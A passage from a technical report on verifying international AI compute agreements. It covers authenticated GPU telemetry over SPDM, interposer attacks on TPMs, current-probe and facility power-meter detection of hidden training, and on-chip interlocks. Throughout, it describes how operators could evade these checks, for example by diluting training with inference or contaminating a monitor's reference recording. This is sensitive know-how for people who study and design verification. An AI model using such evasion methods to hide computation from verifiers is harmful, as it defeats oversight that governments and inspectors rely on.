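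This kind of protection adds little overhead to telemetry. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) found in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* that SPDM took tens of milliseconds to start on a simple virtual device. Encryption slowed long, continuous reads and writes on their virtual hard drive by several orders of magnitude, but a power reading is only a few bytes long. The envelope adds roughly 40 bytes to each message, which takes 3.6 milliseconds to send at nine clock cycles per byte on a 100-kilohertz SMBus. Protecting nine requests and nine replies each second would therefore add about 65 milliseconds of bus time.

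### What happens to a forged reading

Suppose a GPU is drawing 700 W and the operator wants the controller to record 150 W. The GPU's reply contains the number 700,000, in milliwatts, and is number 5,000 in its session. The GPU calculates the authentication code as

t = MAC(K, n, h, m)

where K is the session key, n the sequence number, h the message header and m the content. The controller has the same key, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if it gets the same t.

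An interposer that changes the content from 700,000 to 150,000 also needs a new code. It can recompute the SMBus check byte, but it can't calculate the code without K. A typical code is 16 bytes long, so a random guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38.

Injection fails for the same reason. The interposer could write a new message numbered 5,001 with a reading of 150 W, but it would have no valid code to attach.

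Replay is harder to rule out because a recorded message carries a genuine code. Suppose the GPU reported 90 W in message 1,200 while it was idle, and the interposer sends that message again later in the same session. The code is correct, but the controller has already accepted number 1,200, so it can discard the copy. A message recorded in last week's session, or in another GPU's own session with the controller, fails the code check because those sessions use different keys.

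DMTF's rules leave a small gap because they say only that a receiver "should" discard messages whose sequence numbers it has already accepted, which in standards language is a recommendation. A verifier would need to make this a requirement and test for it. MCTP messages carry only the last 16 bits of the sequence number, which repeat after 65,536 messages, or about 18 hours at one message a second. A copy from the previous cycle still fails because the receiver tracks the other 48 bits and the authentication code is computed using the full number.

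Authentication does not stop an interposer from blocking or delaying messages, and a sequence number shows their order but not when they were sent. The controller therefore needs to set a deadline for each reply and record every missing or rejected one. With OpenBMC's current power driver, an interposer that blocked every reply would freeze the reading at its last genuine value.

### Attesting the firmware once

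Steps 1 to 5 are attestation, which gives the controller signed evidence of which key signed the responses and what firmware the device runs. They don't protect readings that the GPU sends afterwards outside a session. An interposer could relay the whole attestation exchange unchanged, wait for the controller to approve the GPU, and then alter every power reading while the evidence about the firmware remained valid.

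A product can support SPDM without supporting sessions. The documentation for libspdm, DMTF's open-source implementation, lists the certificate, challenge and measurement commands under SPDM 1.0 and the session commands under 1.1. OpenPRoT, an open firmware project for server security chips, requires the attestation commands but leaves key exchange optional. NVIDIA (2025) lists the attestation commands for its networking devices, but not key exchange. A data sheet that lists "SPDM support" therefore doesn't show whether a GPU can protect its telemetry.

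Attestation describes a device at one moment. Firmware can change after an update or a restart, so a controller would need to repeat the measurements, ideally inside the same authenticated session as the readings. A verifier needs both attestation and an authenticated session, because a session without attestation would protect the output of whatever firmware was running.

Unsigned measurements are no use for this purpose because anyone on the link could make them up. SPDM permits them, and DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Architecture White Paper* (2024) explains that a less capable component might offer only those, leaving the requester to decide whether to accept it.

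### Where the protection ends

A secured message is protected only between the two devices that hold the session key. If those are the GPU and the controller, any device between them, including the multiplexer, an interposer or a bridge that forwards MCTP traffic, can at worst block or delay a message. This would prevent an operator from changing a reading at several places where that is otherwise possible. The GPU's certificate would also identify the GPU, making the memory chip with the card's serial number much less important.

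In some existing designs, the session would end at an intermediate controller instead of at the source of the readings. A session with the satellite controller on one of AMD's Alveo cards would protect the copy of the readings stored there, but not their transfer from the sensors. A session between a shared baseboard's management controller and the BMC would likewise leave the GPUs' own links exposed. A plain sensor chip on an I2C bus can't take part in a session because it has neither a key nor the means to run the protocol.

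At the other end of the link, the controller unwraps the secured message and is left with an ordinary, unprotected number. Both ends use the same session key, so the controller could have produced any message it records as coming from the GPU. A verifier who doesn't already trust the controller can't treat a log of secured messages as proof of what the GPU sent. The approach therefore depends on the third condition, secure boot of the monitor, which an operator's ordinary BMC doesn't meet.

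To avoid this, the GPU could sign its readings with its private key, using a nonce that the verifier supplies. The controller could then forward the signed readings but not alter them. SPDM may already allow this, because the standard leaves the contents of a measurement open. Cremers and colleagues describe a measurement as anything from a hash of the device's state to a function that the manufacturer defines, so a manufacturer could presumably include power and utilization. Each batch of readings would need a signature, which takes more computation than a session code but very little for a GPU at one batch a second. A signature from any signer would still only show where the readings came from, not that they are accurate.

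### What formal analysis has established

SPDM is too complicated for a careful reading of the standard to show that it works. When Cremers and colleagues published the first substantial analysis in 2023, the public documentation contained only a three-page discussion of threats. It took them six to seven person-months to translate version 1.2.1 into a form that Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, could process.

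The attacker in their model can read, drop, change and insert any message on the network but can't break the cryptography, which describes an interposer well. They proved that a controller that completes the challenge is talking to the holder of the expected private key, if that key is still secret. They proved the same for signed measurements, along with the integrity of the measurements in transit. They also proved that an attacker can't learn the session secret when the controller is talking to a GPU whose key hasn't been compromised.

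Researchers also found weaknesses in SPDM's design. In one mode, two devices share a secret key in advance, and the responder may leave out its own nonce. Protection against replay can then depend on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes, which is too short to be safe. SPDM also lets devices use counters instead of random numbers in some places, provided the values never repeat, but a reset could wipe the counter unless the device keeps it in permanent memory. Manufacturers can also define their own commands, and a badly designed one could reuse the protocol's secrets and undermine the security proofs. Telemetry commands are often specific to a manufacturer, but they avoid this problem if they are sent only as content inside the session.

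The 2023 proofs covered each session setup mode separately, because Tamarin couldn't handle them all at once, so they couldn't rule out an attack that mixed steps from two modes. In a follow-up in December 2024, the same three researchers modeled the modes together and found such an attack, which broke authentication in the shared-key mode.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), a public record of the flaw in libspdm, lists every version from 1.0 to 2.3 as affected. The flaw affects responders that support both the ordinary key exchange and the shared-key mode and that require mutual authentication. The entry attributes the flaw to the software, not the SPDM specification, but the follow-up concluded that the standard allowed it too. DMTF's developers patched libspdm, and the standard now includes a fix. The researchers then proved that the repaired protocol is free of such cross-mode attacks.

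The flaw let an attacker deceive the responder about the requester's identity, and OpenCVE lists requesters as unaffected. If the GPU was the responder, an impostor might have posed as the controller and perhaps changed a power cap, but could not have used the flaw to send the controller false readings. Even so, the flaw is a reason to switch off any mode that a governance controller doesn't need. The proofs also cover only the protocol as written, so a programming error in a GPU's firmware could still defeat it.

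More important for governance, Cremers and colleagues also point out that SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices. A correct answer to the challenge shows that the private key was used in the exchange, but not that the key is in the GPU at the other end of the controller's cable.

### Redirection to a different chip

The same problem affects the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that records which software a computer loaded at startup and signs a report of it. The TPM often sits on a separate module, and its link to the main processor is vulnerable to an interposer. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (draft for public comment, 28 May 2026) proposes a defense that covers BMCs as well as main processors.

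The draft assumes an attacker who can watch the link, block or change messages, send commands to the TPM, and make the processor boot altered software. The attacker doesn't always need physical access. On some systems, a programmable chip already sits between the processor and the TPM, and an attacker who takes it over remotely can use it as an interposer.

Encrypting the link isn't enough by itself, because the processor can set up an encrypted connection with the wrong TPM. As the processor starts up, each stage of software records the next one in the TPM before starting it. An attacker who wants to run altered software can divert the true record to a second TPM, or to a program that imitates one, while sending the genuine TPM the record that a verifier expects. The attacker then reconnects the genuine TPM, which signs a report showing the expected software, even though the processor's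 connection was encrypted and no messages were lost.

The Trusted Computing Group answers this with device identity keys, using its own DICE standard (Device Identifier Composition Engine). A DICE chip contains a secret unique to that chip. At startup, it combines the secret with a hash of the firmware to derive a key:

key = f(device secret, hash of firmware)

Changing the firmware changes the hash and therefore the key. A certificate chain traces back to the chip's manufacturer and includes the measurements, so a verifier can see which chip is responding and which firmware produced the key.

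In the proposed defense, the processor's firmware adds the TPM's public key to these measurements before it opens an SPDM session. If the attacker substitutes a second TPM, that TPM's key appears in the processor's certificate instead of the genuine TPM's key. Later stages of startup check that the TPM's key hasn't changed. If they detect a swap or a missing command, they disable the processor's own key until the next restart.

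A remote verifier, rather than the processor, checks whether the processor has the right TPM. It compares the identities of the processor and the TPM with a certificate that lists which parts belong in the computer. It also requires a signature on a fresh nonce, to make sure that the evidence describes the computer's present state.

The draft does not cover unknown bugs in approved firmware, theft of the chip's secret, attacks that open a chip's package, interference inside a chip, or denial of service. It has no test results, and the Trusted Computing Group warns readers not to design products from it yet.

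### How far the comparison with a TPM holds

Much of this applies to a governance controller. The controller could record the public key of each GPU it talks to, and a remote verifier could compare those keys with a register of which GPU belongs in which server. The verifier would then detect a substitute GPU from outside the register, even if it was genuine and had a valid certificate. If the controller is a BMC, the same mechanism could show the verifier which software the BMC started with, which would help meet the condition that an operator's ordinary BMC does not satisfy.

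The comparison is weaker for relay, where the controller's queries go to a different genuine device. Suppose the registered GPU sits idle and responds to every query while an unregistered GPU does the training. The session still has the right key, fresh nonces and an unbroken series of messages. In the TPM case, the processor's identity key and its record of the startup software come from the same chip that runs the software, which ties the identity to what is being verified. An SPDM session with a GPU has no comparable tie to a particular training run.

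A verifier can compare a firmware measurement with a list of approved hashes, which reveals even a single wrong bit. No such list exists for a power reading, since both 150 W and 700 W are normal at different times.

The Trusted Computing Group's defense suits a data-center owner who wants the machine to work properly and worries about an intruder or a corrupt supplier. In the governance case, the owner is the suspect and has years of undisturbed access and as many spare GPUs as it cares to buy. Excluding attacks that open a chip to extract its secret is reasonable in the first case but much less so in the second. The defense still has some value against such an owner, because each chip has its own secret and the owner would have to repeat the extraction for every GPU it wanted to imitate. Denial of service also needs different treatment. An owner who loses contact with a TPM ordinarily has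 a broken server to repair, but an owner under inspection may prefer a missing reading to a true one, so the rules would have to treat prolonged silence as a possible violation.

In the draft, the Trusted Computing Group prefers to keep measurements inside the processor's package, where no interposer can reach them, and protects the external link only for measurements that must cross it. Applied to telemetry, this preference would favor a GPU that signs its own readings for the verifier over one that sends them to a controller through a protected session.

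## The case for sensors owned by the verifier

Even a signed power reading comes from the GPU's own sensors and firmware. A verifier could avoid relying on either by putting its own power meter on the cable that feeds the GPU. To change the meter's reading without tampering with the meter, the operator would have to change how much power the GPU draws, which depends on the work the GPU is doing.

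Baker, Kulp and colleagues make the general argument for separate hardware in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Security features built into a GPU share a chip with the parts that do the computing, so improving them could mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip, and a serious flaw found later could mean replacing millions of GPUs. A separate sensor can be simple, come from a supplier the verifier trusts, and be added to GPUs already in service. They would use such sensors to look for undeclared computation, which would show up as declared work that runs too slowly, power use that the declared work can't explain, or an electrical pattern that doesn't match it. They also warn that the approach has unsolved technical problems and that someone would have to make and install all the sensors. Between September and November 2026, three studies tested parts of the idea.

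### How a Rogowski probe works

A Rogowski probe is a flexible coil that clips around a cable, so nobody has to cut the cable or unplug the GPU. Current in the cable creates a magnetic field around it. When the current changes, so does the field, and the changing field induces a voltage in the coil. Ray and Hewson (2000), in *High Performance Rogowski Current Transducers*, give this voltage as

E = H × dI/dt

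where dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes and H is the coil's sensitivity, which depends on how closely wound and how thick the coil is. A circuit called an integrator then adds up the voltage over time, which turns a record of changes back into the shape of the current.

A steady current has a dI/dt of zero, so the coil produces no voltage whether the cable carries 5 amps or 50. In principle, an integrator running since the GPU was switched on could keep a running total, but PEM, a probe maker, explains in *What is a Rogowski coil?* that integrators amplify low frequencies the most, so slow drift and noise would soon swamp the total. Makers therefore filter out the lowest frequencies. This lets the probe measure small variations on top of a large steady current, which is what a GPU's supply cable carries.

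Suppose a GPU on a 12-volt supply drops from 600 W to 480 W. Its current falls from 50 amps to 40, so a probe that produces 50 millivolts per amp, like the one in both GPU experiments below, outputs a 500-millivolt step. That probe filters out frequencies below 34 Hz, so the step mostly fades within 10 milliseconds, even if the GPU stays at 480 W.

A Rogowski probe responds only to changes in the magnetic field, so it can't directly catch the simplest kind of false reading. If the BMC receives a reading of 150 W from a GPU that is steadily drawing 700 W, the probe's output doesn't include the actual power level. To measure that level, a verifier needs a different instrument, such as a Hall-effect sensor, which responds to the magnetic field itself.

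The probe does record in detail how the current varies. A working GPU's current ripples constantly, and the ripple gets stronger and weaker as the GPU moves from one part of a job to the next. The probe filters out changes as slow as a one-second training step, but an analyst can still follow such a step by tracking the strength of the faster ripple.

### Recognizing training on one GPU

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe around the positive wires of the power cable to an NVIDIA H200 NVL, a data-center GPU on a plug-in card. They left out the return wires, which carry the same current in the opposite direction and would have canceled the signal. They recorded five-second traces at 10 million samples a second.

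The 930 genuine traces covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and copying memory. A classifier reduced each trace to 30 features, none of which depended on the absolute size of the signal, and used them to decide whether the GPU was doing training, inference or non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models missing from its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

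Training stands out mainly because each step ends with an optimizer update, when the GPU changes the model's parameters. Inference has no such phase. The GPU probably spends the update waiting for its memory, so its current becomes quieter and varies more slowly. Nearly all of the signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate to 38,000 samples a second, slightly below that of an audio CD. A verifier could therefore use much cheaper recording equipment than theirs.

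They then disguised training as inference in four ways and recorded another 680 traces. To estimate how well the classifier would detect an unfamiliar disguise, they trained it on three of the four and tested it on the one left out.

| Evasion class | Detected by a classifier that had seen no evasion | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three | Training throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
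| Splitting up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models, and the throughput losses come from four of those models. A 28% loss means a training run takes 1.4 times as long, and a 69% loss means it takes 3.3 times as long. Falsifying telemetry causes no comparable slowdown. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the main advantage of an external probe is that evading it requires substantial changes to the workload.

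Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect because its optimizer updates take up only about 1% of a trace, so they barely affect features averaged over five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to detect a single update, which appears as a brief, deep dip in the current with mostly low-frequency content. This raised detection to 98–100%. But they designed the rule around a disguise they already knew, so the 48–88% is a better guide to how the classifier would do against a new one. They set the rule's threshold so that it added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it added some on others.

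The 48–88% is higher than the 43% for Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier on its hardest LoRA runs, perhaps partly because the probe records much finer detail. But unlike Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their evasions against a known classifier.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier trained on examples of cheating may miss kinds of cheating it hasn't seen. To avoid this problem, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that an inspector with temporary access record the signatures of the operator's declared work, and that the verifier later investigate anything that departs from them. To evade this check, hidden training has to look like the declared work, which is harder than just not looking like training.

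Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 NVL with the same type of probe, and found no earlier experiment that had done so with sensors outside the chip. Kimpson made 23.4 hours of long recordings instead of short clips, so that the method could run as a continuous monitor. The declared work was idling and two parts of inference, prefill (reading a prompt) and decode (generating the answer). The model had 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

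The monitor scored five-second windows of data, one starting every second, using an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data. The forest repeatedly splits the windows at random values of random features. A window unlike the rest ends up alone after only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work only, then set the threshold so that 95% of windows from separate recordings of declared work scored below it. An alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

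Although the forest had never seen any training, it flagged at least 99.9% of windows in each of five groups of evasion: time-sharing, co-location, timing jitter, padding and power caps. On a separate day, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recording didn't cut short, typically 3 seconds after they began. (For 47 of them, an alarm was already active at the start. Kimpson counted these because the monitor had flagged few of the windows between episodes.)

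The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but Kimpson calculates that the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. Even one alarm per 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,000 alarms an hour across 10,000 GPUs.

The gap between permitted and hidden work was also small. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and windows of co-located training, ordinary training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, but choosing different parts of the calibration recordings could have raised it as high as 0.641. The lowest score from a hidden run was 0.658.

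An alarm from this monitor means the GPU did something undeclared, which needn't be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson responds that an agreement can require operators to declare everything, and that an alarm should be treated like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry without proving a violation. Declaring everything could be a lot of work for an operator that serves many models to millions of users. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged every window of prefill, so the verifier would need recordings of each declared workload. Kimpson didn't test how that effort grows with the number of workloads.

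The alternative also has trouble with unfamiliar legitimate work. Kimpson trained classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained to resist evasion labeled all of the declared prefill as training. The version without that training labeled only 2.4% of it as training but completely missed one of the three co-located runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, because Kimpson's version of the method was 91% accurate on the original data instead of 97%. Still, a verifier using either classifier could not have known in advance which mistake the classifier would make.

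### A contaminated reference recording

The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording, because it is made on the operator's GPU while the operator controls the software. If the recording includes some training, the monitor can stop detecting hidden training without any sign of a fault.

A small amount of training in the recordings used to set the threshold can hide later training from the monitor. Kimpson had 340 windows of declared work, about 28 minutes, and set the threshold so that 5% of them would exceed it. Adding 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, made training just over 5% of the total (18 of 358). The top 5% of scores then came from training, so the threshold rose to the level of training scores. Detection of the hardest co-located run fell from 100% to zero. The higher threshold also produced fewer alarms on declared work, so the monitor seemed to be working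 better.

If the recordings used to fit the forest include training, the forest learns to treat training as normal. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the monitor flagged none of an ordinary full fine-tuning run but still flagged all of a LoRA run. Hiding the hardest co-located run this way took about 60% contamination.

The reference can fail even if nobody cheats. Kimpson left idling and prefill out of the fit but kept idling in the recordings used to set the threshold, a mistake that an honest inspector could make. The forest gave idling high anomaly scores, which raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of both the fit and the threshold recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle, which made it useless, but a verifier would have noticed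 that failure.

A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the mistake with idling, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It would not have exposed the 18 added windows, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. Kimpson concludes that the test has to use work as close to the declared work as the hidden training would be. The verifier then has to guess what an evader might try, and much of the reason for using declared work was to avoid such guesses.

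Kimpson's main remedy is for the verifier to witness the reference recording under conditions where the operator can't train. The recording should also cover several days, because a reference from one day flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days. Kimpson compares this with nuclear disarmament, where inspectors may check each warhead against a template and the hard part is showing that the template is a real warhead.

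To witness a recording properly, inspectors have to know what software the GPU is running, and external sensors were supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary. But they need that trust only for a few supervised sessions, perhaps using software they install themselves, and not for years of normal operation. Baker and colleagues suggest making the recordings on the verifier's own GPUs. This would keep the operator's training out of the reference recordings, but it works only if signatures carry over from one chip to another.

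### One meter for a whole data center

Putting a probe on every GPU could require tens of thousands of probes at one site. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether a single power meter on the facility's supply could detect a large training run. Mains current alternates 50 or 60 times a second, so a suitable Rogowski coil on the supply can measure its full size.

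GPUs that are training a model together all compute at the same time, then pause to exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Their combined power draw rises and falls at the same rate, which produces a peak near 1 Hz in its frequency spectrum. Inference has no such shared rhythm because the mix of requests keeps changing.

The rhythm speeds up and slows down as machines overheat or network links get congested, so a test for a fixed frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a wandering signal. They divided five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how far each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz stood out within its frame. The Viterbi algorithm then found the path from frame to frame with the highest value of

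V = (total prominence along the path − penalty for changes of frequency) / number of frames

A real rhythm gets a high score even if it drifts, because the path can follow it. Random fluctuations rarely line up from one frame to the next.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method detected every training run when the drift was moderate and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed peak detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% with a small amount of drift. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The one-second power readings that the OCP draft requires would therefore be too slow for this method, even if they were genuine.

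Of eight classes of evasion, only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid training in most five-minute windows. It did not reduce throughput, but the model learned less from the same data. The most effective version hid training in 73% of windows, but a verifier who combined a full day's evidence still caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day. Most of the remaining runs would have escaped this test however long it ran.

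Kimpson and colleagues measured how much extra compute this evasion requires by training a model with 30 million parameters. The evader needed 93% more compute than an honest developer to train the model equally well, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings to suit the evasion. A second version of the evasion needed 267% more, and the verifier caught every run of it within six hours. Nobody knows whether these percentages would be similar for a frontier model, which is thousands of times larger.

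All of the detection results come from simulated power traces. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training with a published model based on real measurements, but they had to invent their own model of inference and couldn't check it against a real facility. Classifiers can also mistake other periodic work, such as inference requests arriving at regular intervals, for training. In a related test that included such requests, more elaborate classifiers labeled at least 97% of the traces from five non-training loads as training.

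Batteries or other energy storage could also smooth the power draw that the meter measures, and data centers may install these anyway to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can put a meter between the storage and the GPUs. It could also meter the storage itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is inside the racks, though, the verifier's meters have to go there too, and much of the convenience of a single meter is lost.

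### What power shows about the amount of computation

Many proposals would limit how much computation an operator does, as well as what kind. Power seems a natural way to check this, since every operation uses energy. The same three researchers examined how well it works in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They write the total energy as

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E_0

where C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind of operation uses, and E_0 is everything else, such as idle power. The verifier knows C_d, but the meter measures only E.

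However, r_d varies. On an NVIDIA A100, an operation used between 0.8 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the data. An honest verifier has to allow for the highest figure, so if the declared work used the lowest, the difference could have powered hidden work.

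Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The uncertainty in r_d is then 1.09 × 0.42, or about 0.46 in these units. Hidden operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so this uncertainty could conceal work equal to 90% of the GPU's capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 26%, for a total of 1.16 times capacity. The total can exceed 1 because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations and hidden work could use a faster 8-bit format. This worst case assumes that everything favors the operator at once. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

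The worst case falls to 5.9% if the verifier re-runs the declared work on its own hardware, hidden work resembles the transformer computations that were measured, and the GPU never has the low idle power of a cold card. But re-running the work helps much less if the verifier doesn't know the GPU's clock speed, and no method of observing clock speed independently is ready for use. A power meter is therefore much better at recognizing that training is happening than at measuring how much hidden work a GPU has done.

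### Protecting the sensor

All three detection studies assume that the operator can't interfere with the instrument. Kimpson states this assumption explicitly, and Gargiulo and Kulp say that a real probe would need its own tamper-resistant protection.

That protection has to cover the cable and the digitizer as well as the coil. The probe outputs a small voltage, which can't carry a signature, so anyone who reached the cable could substitute another signal. Once the digitizer has turned the voltage into numbers, those numbers can be altered or replayed unless they are authenticated. The digitizer would have to sit next to the coil in a sealed housing and authenticate the readings before they leave it. The coil also has to enclose every wire that carries power to the GPU, which it didn't in these experiments because the card drew some of its current through the PCIe slot.

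Baker and colleagues propose jointly vetted open designs for the sensors, supply chains the verifier trusts, tamper-evident enclosures, and routine inspection of a random sample. Using them moves the security problem from the GPU to the sensor, which is far easier to secure because it does one job, the verifier can choose who makes it, and replacing a flawed one doesn't require replacing a GPU worth tens of thousands of dollars.

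The operator has its own reason to distrust the sensor, since a detailed recording of the supply current could be used for espionage. Researchers have recovered the design and parameters of AI models, and even users' text, from physical signals from hardware. Baker and colleagues would let the operator scan the devices, take some of them apart, keep them off the internet and limit what data leaves the building. Sampling as slowly as will work should also help, since two readings a second from a whole facility presumably reveal much less than millions a second from one GPU.

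Access is a more lasting burden. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would need physical access to the GPUs and probably a continuous presence on site, whereas a verifier could collect authenticated telemetry remotely. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked in sensitive sites for decades, escorted at all times by representatives of the host country. But a data center changes more often than a missile silo, and inspectors would have to fit and seal a probe each time a GPU was added or moved.

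It is also unclear how widely the GPU results apply. Both probe experiments used an H200 NVL from the same hosting company, and neither tested a GPU that was training as part of a large cluster. Gargiulo and Kulp are encouraged that Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier worked on GPU models it had not seen, but this is only indirect evidence, because telemetry and supply current are different signals. Kimpson's method depends less on results carrying over between GPUs, because it makes the reference recording on the same GPU that it later monitors.

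Finally, supply current doesn't identify the chip. The classifiers use features that different models and workloads share, and no one has shown that they could tell one H200 from another. A probe measures only what is at the end of its cable, so it misses a GPU plugged in elsewhere. None of the three studies presents current measurement as a complete system, and Gargiulo and Kulp describe their probe as an extra layer alongside telemetry. To find the chips themselves, Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count them, check their unique identifiers, and compare the building's total power with what the declared chips should need. Baker and colleagues also propose checking random samples of chips at every stage from the factory to their destruction.

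An SPDM session could identify the GPU, which the probe cannot do, but the verifier would still need evidence that the current the probe measures goes to that same GPU.

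## The case for tying the controller to the computation itself

An authenticated session shows whose key protected a reading, and a probe shows that something on the cable is under heavy load. In both cases the controller is separate from the computation and learns about it indirectly. The alternative is to make the controller depend on something the computation needs, so that falsifying the evidence also spoils or delays the work.

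Researchers have proposed tying the controller to the computation by routing the GPU's data through a checking processor, timing the GPU on test problems, or building the check into the GPU's circuits. The test problems run on today's GPUs, but the other approaches need new network cards or new chips.

### A checking processor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne call the FlexHEG component on the accelerator's main data path the "interlock." In the strictest version, all data and instructions entering the accelerator pass through it, and the Guarantee Processor can read them there. The GPU uses the same copy of the data, so any false data would also end up in the training run.

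Existing servers have a suitable place for an interlock in the network interface controller, the card that connects a server's GPUs to the rest of the data center. A large training run occupies many servers, which constantly exchange results through these cards. Modern cards handle up to 100 gigabytes a second and have programmable processors and encryption hardware. Amazon already uses its own cards, called Nitro, to keep customers' virtual machines apart.

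Petrie and Aarne would also use the cards to control which accelerators can work together:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others.
2. Each Guarantee Processor looks up the public keys of the declared recipients, either in a local table or by asking an outside governance system for permission.
3. It generates a random session key and sends each recipient an encrypted copy.
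4. The card encrypts all outgoing data with that key, so no other device can read it.

The verifier would then know which accelerators are working together. This is hard to learn from one GPU at a time, because each GPU mostly multiplies matrices whatever the job is. The operator also couldn't secretly add an unregistered GPU to a registered cluster, since it would have no keys. The system would still not cover a cluster built entirely from GPUs with ordinary network cards.

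The most detailed application is counting the operations that went into a model. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the local data, and attaches it to everything it sends. Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the interlocks kept only a running total, A would receive a total of 3,000 and add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000. With separate entries, the log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes.

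Data from outside needs its own rule, because an operator could disguise the results of an earlier training run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for the data, or that the interlock accept it only after a delay.

The interlock's weak point is its count of each accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that this count is accurate, and suggest getting it from performance counters, the code sent to the accelerator or its power use. Counters and power readings are telemetry. The interlock would protect the counts as they travel around the cluster, but a GPU that reported only half its operations would make the total wrong on every machine that used its results.

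### What an interlock misses

Much more data moves within and between nearby GPUs than through the network card. According to Petrie and Aarne, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory, 900 with neighboring GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections, and 128 over PCIe toward the wider network. In an NVL72 rack, NVLink joins all 72 GPUs through separate switches. An interlock in the network card would therefore miss the data those GPUs send one another, and a job that fit in one rack might barely use the card.

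An interlock closer to the chip would capture more traffic but would have to be much faster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's PCIe traffic would take the equivalent of 0.5% of its computing power. The figure rises to about 3% for NVLink and 11% for memory. They don't estimate how much an interlock would slow the GPU down, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the published literature has not addressed this question.

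Even a perfect record of the traffic wouldn't show what happens inside one accelerator. A GPU could run hidden calculations alongside its declared inference without changing its traffic, as long as the hidden results stay in memory. To check for this, Petrie and Aarne propose that developers declare each operation as the GPU performs it. The Guarantee Processor would then read parts of the GPU's memory and recompute a random sample of the results.

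Random checks detect false declarations well. If 1,000 blocks of results don't match the declared operations and the processor checks one block in 192, the chance that it misses all of them is (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. A match shows that the GPU did the declared work, but the GPU could have done other work too. To rule that out, the verifier would have to account for all of the GPU's time or monitor every instruction it receives, and instructions normally come from the server's main processor without passing through the network card.

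### What a tamper-protected enclosure adds

An interlock is useless if the operator can run a cable around it or copy its keys. FlexHEG therefore puts the accelerator, its memory and the Guarantee Processor inside a secure enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-detection system that erases the private key the device uses to sign its claims and could also permanently disable the GPU by blowing microscopic fuses on the chip.

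A simpler, tamper-evident enclosure may be enough for verification alone, because it shows an inspector that someone has opened it, which deters an operator who wants to cheat undetected. It does little against a state that has decided to break an agreement openly, so a system meant to prevent forbidden use needs an enclosure that responds to tampering at once. One design embeds a conducting mesh in the walls and continually measures its resistance. Cutting the mesh changes the resistance and triggers the response, and a battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off.

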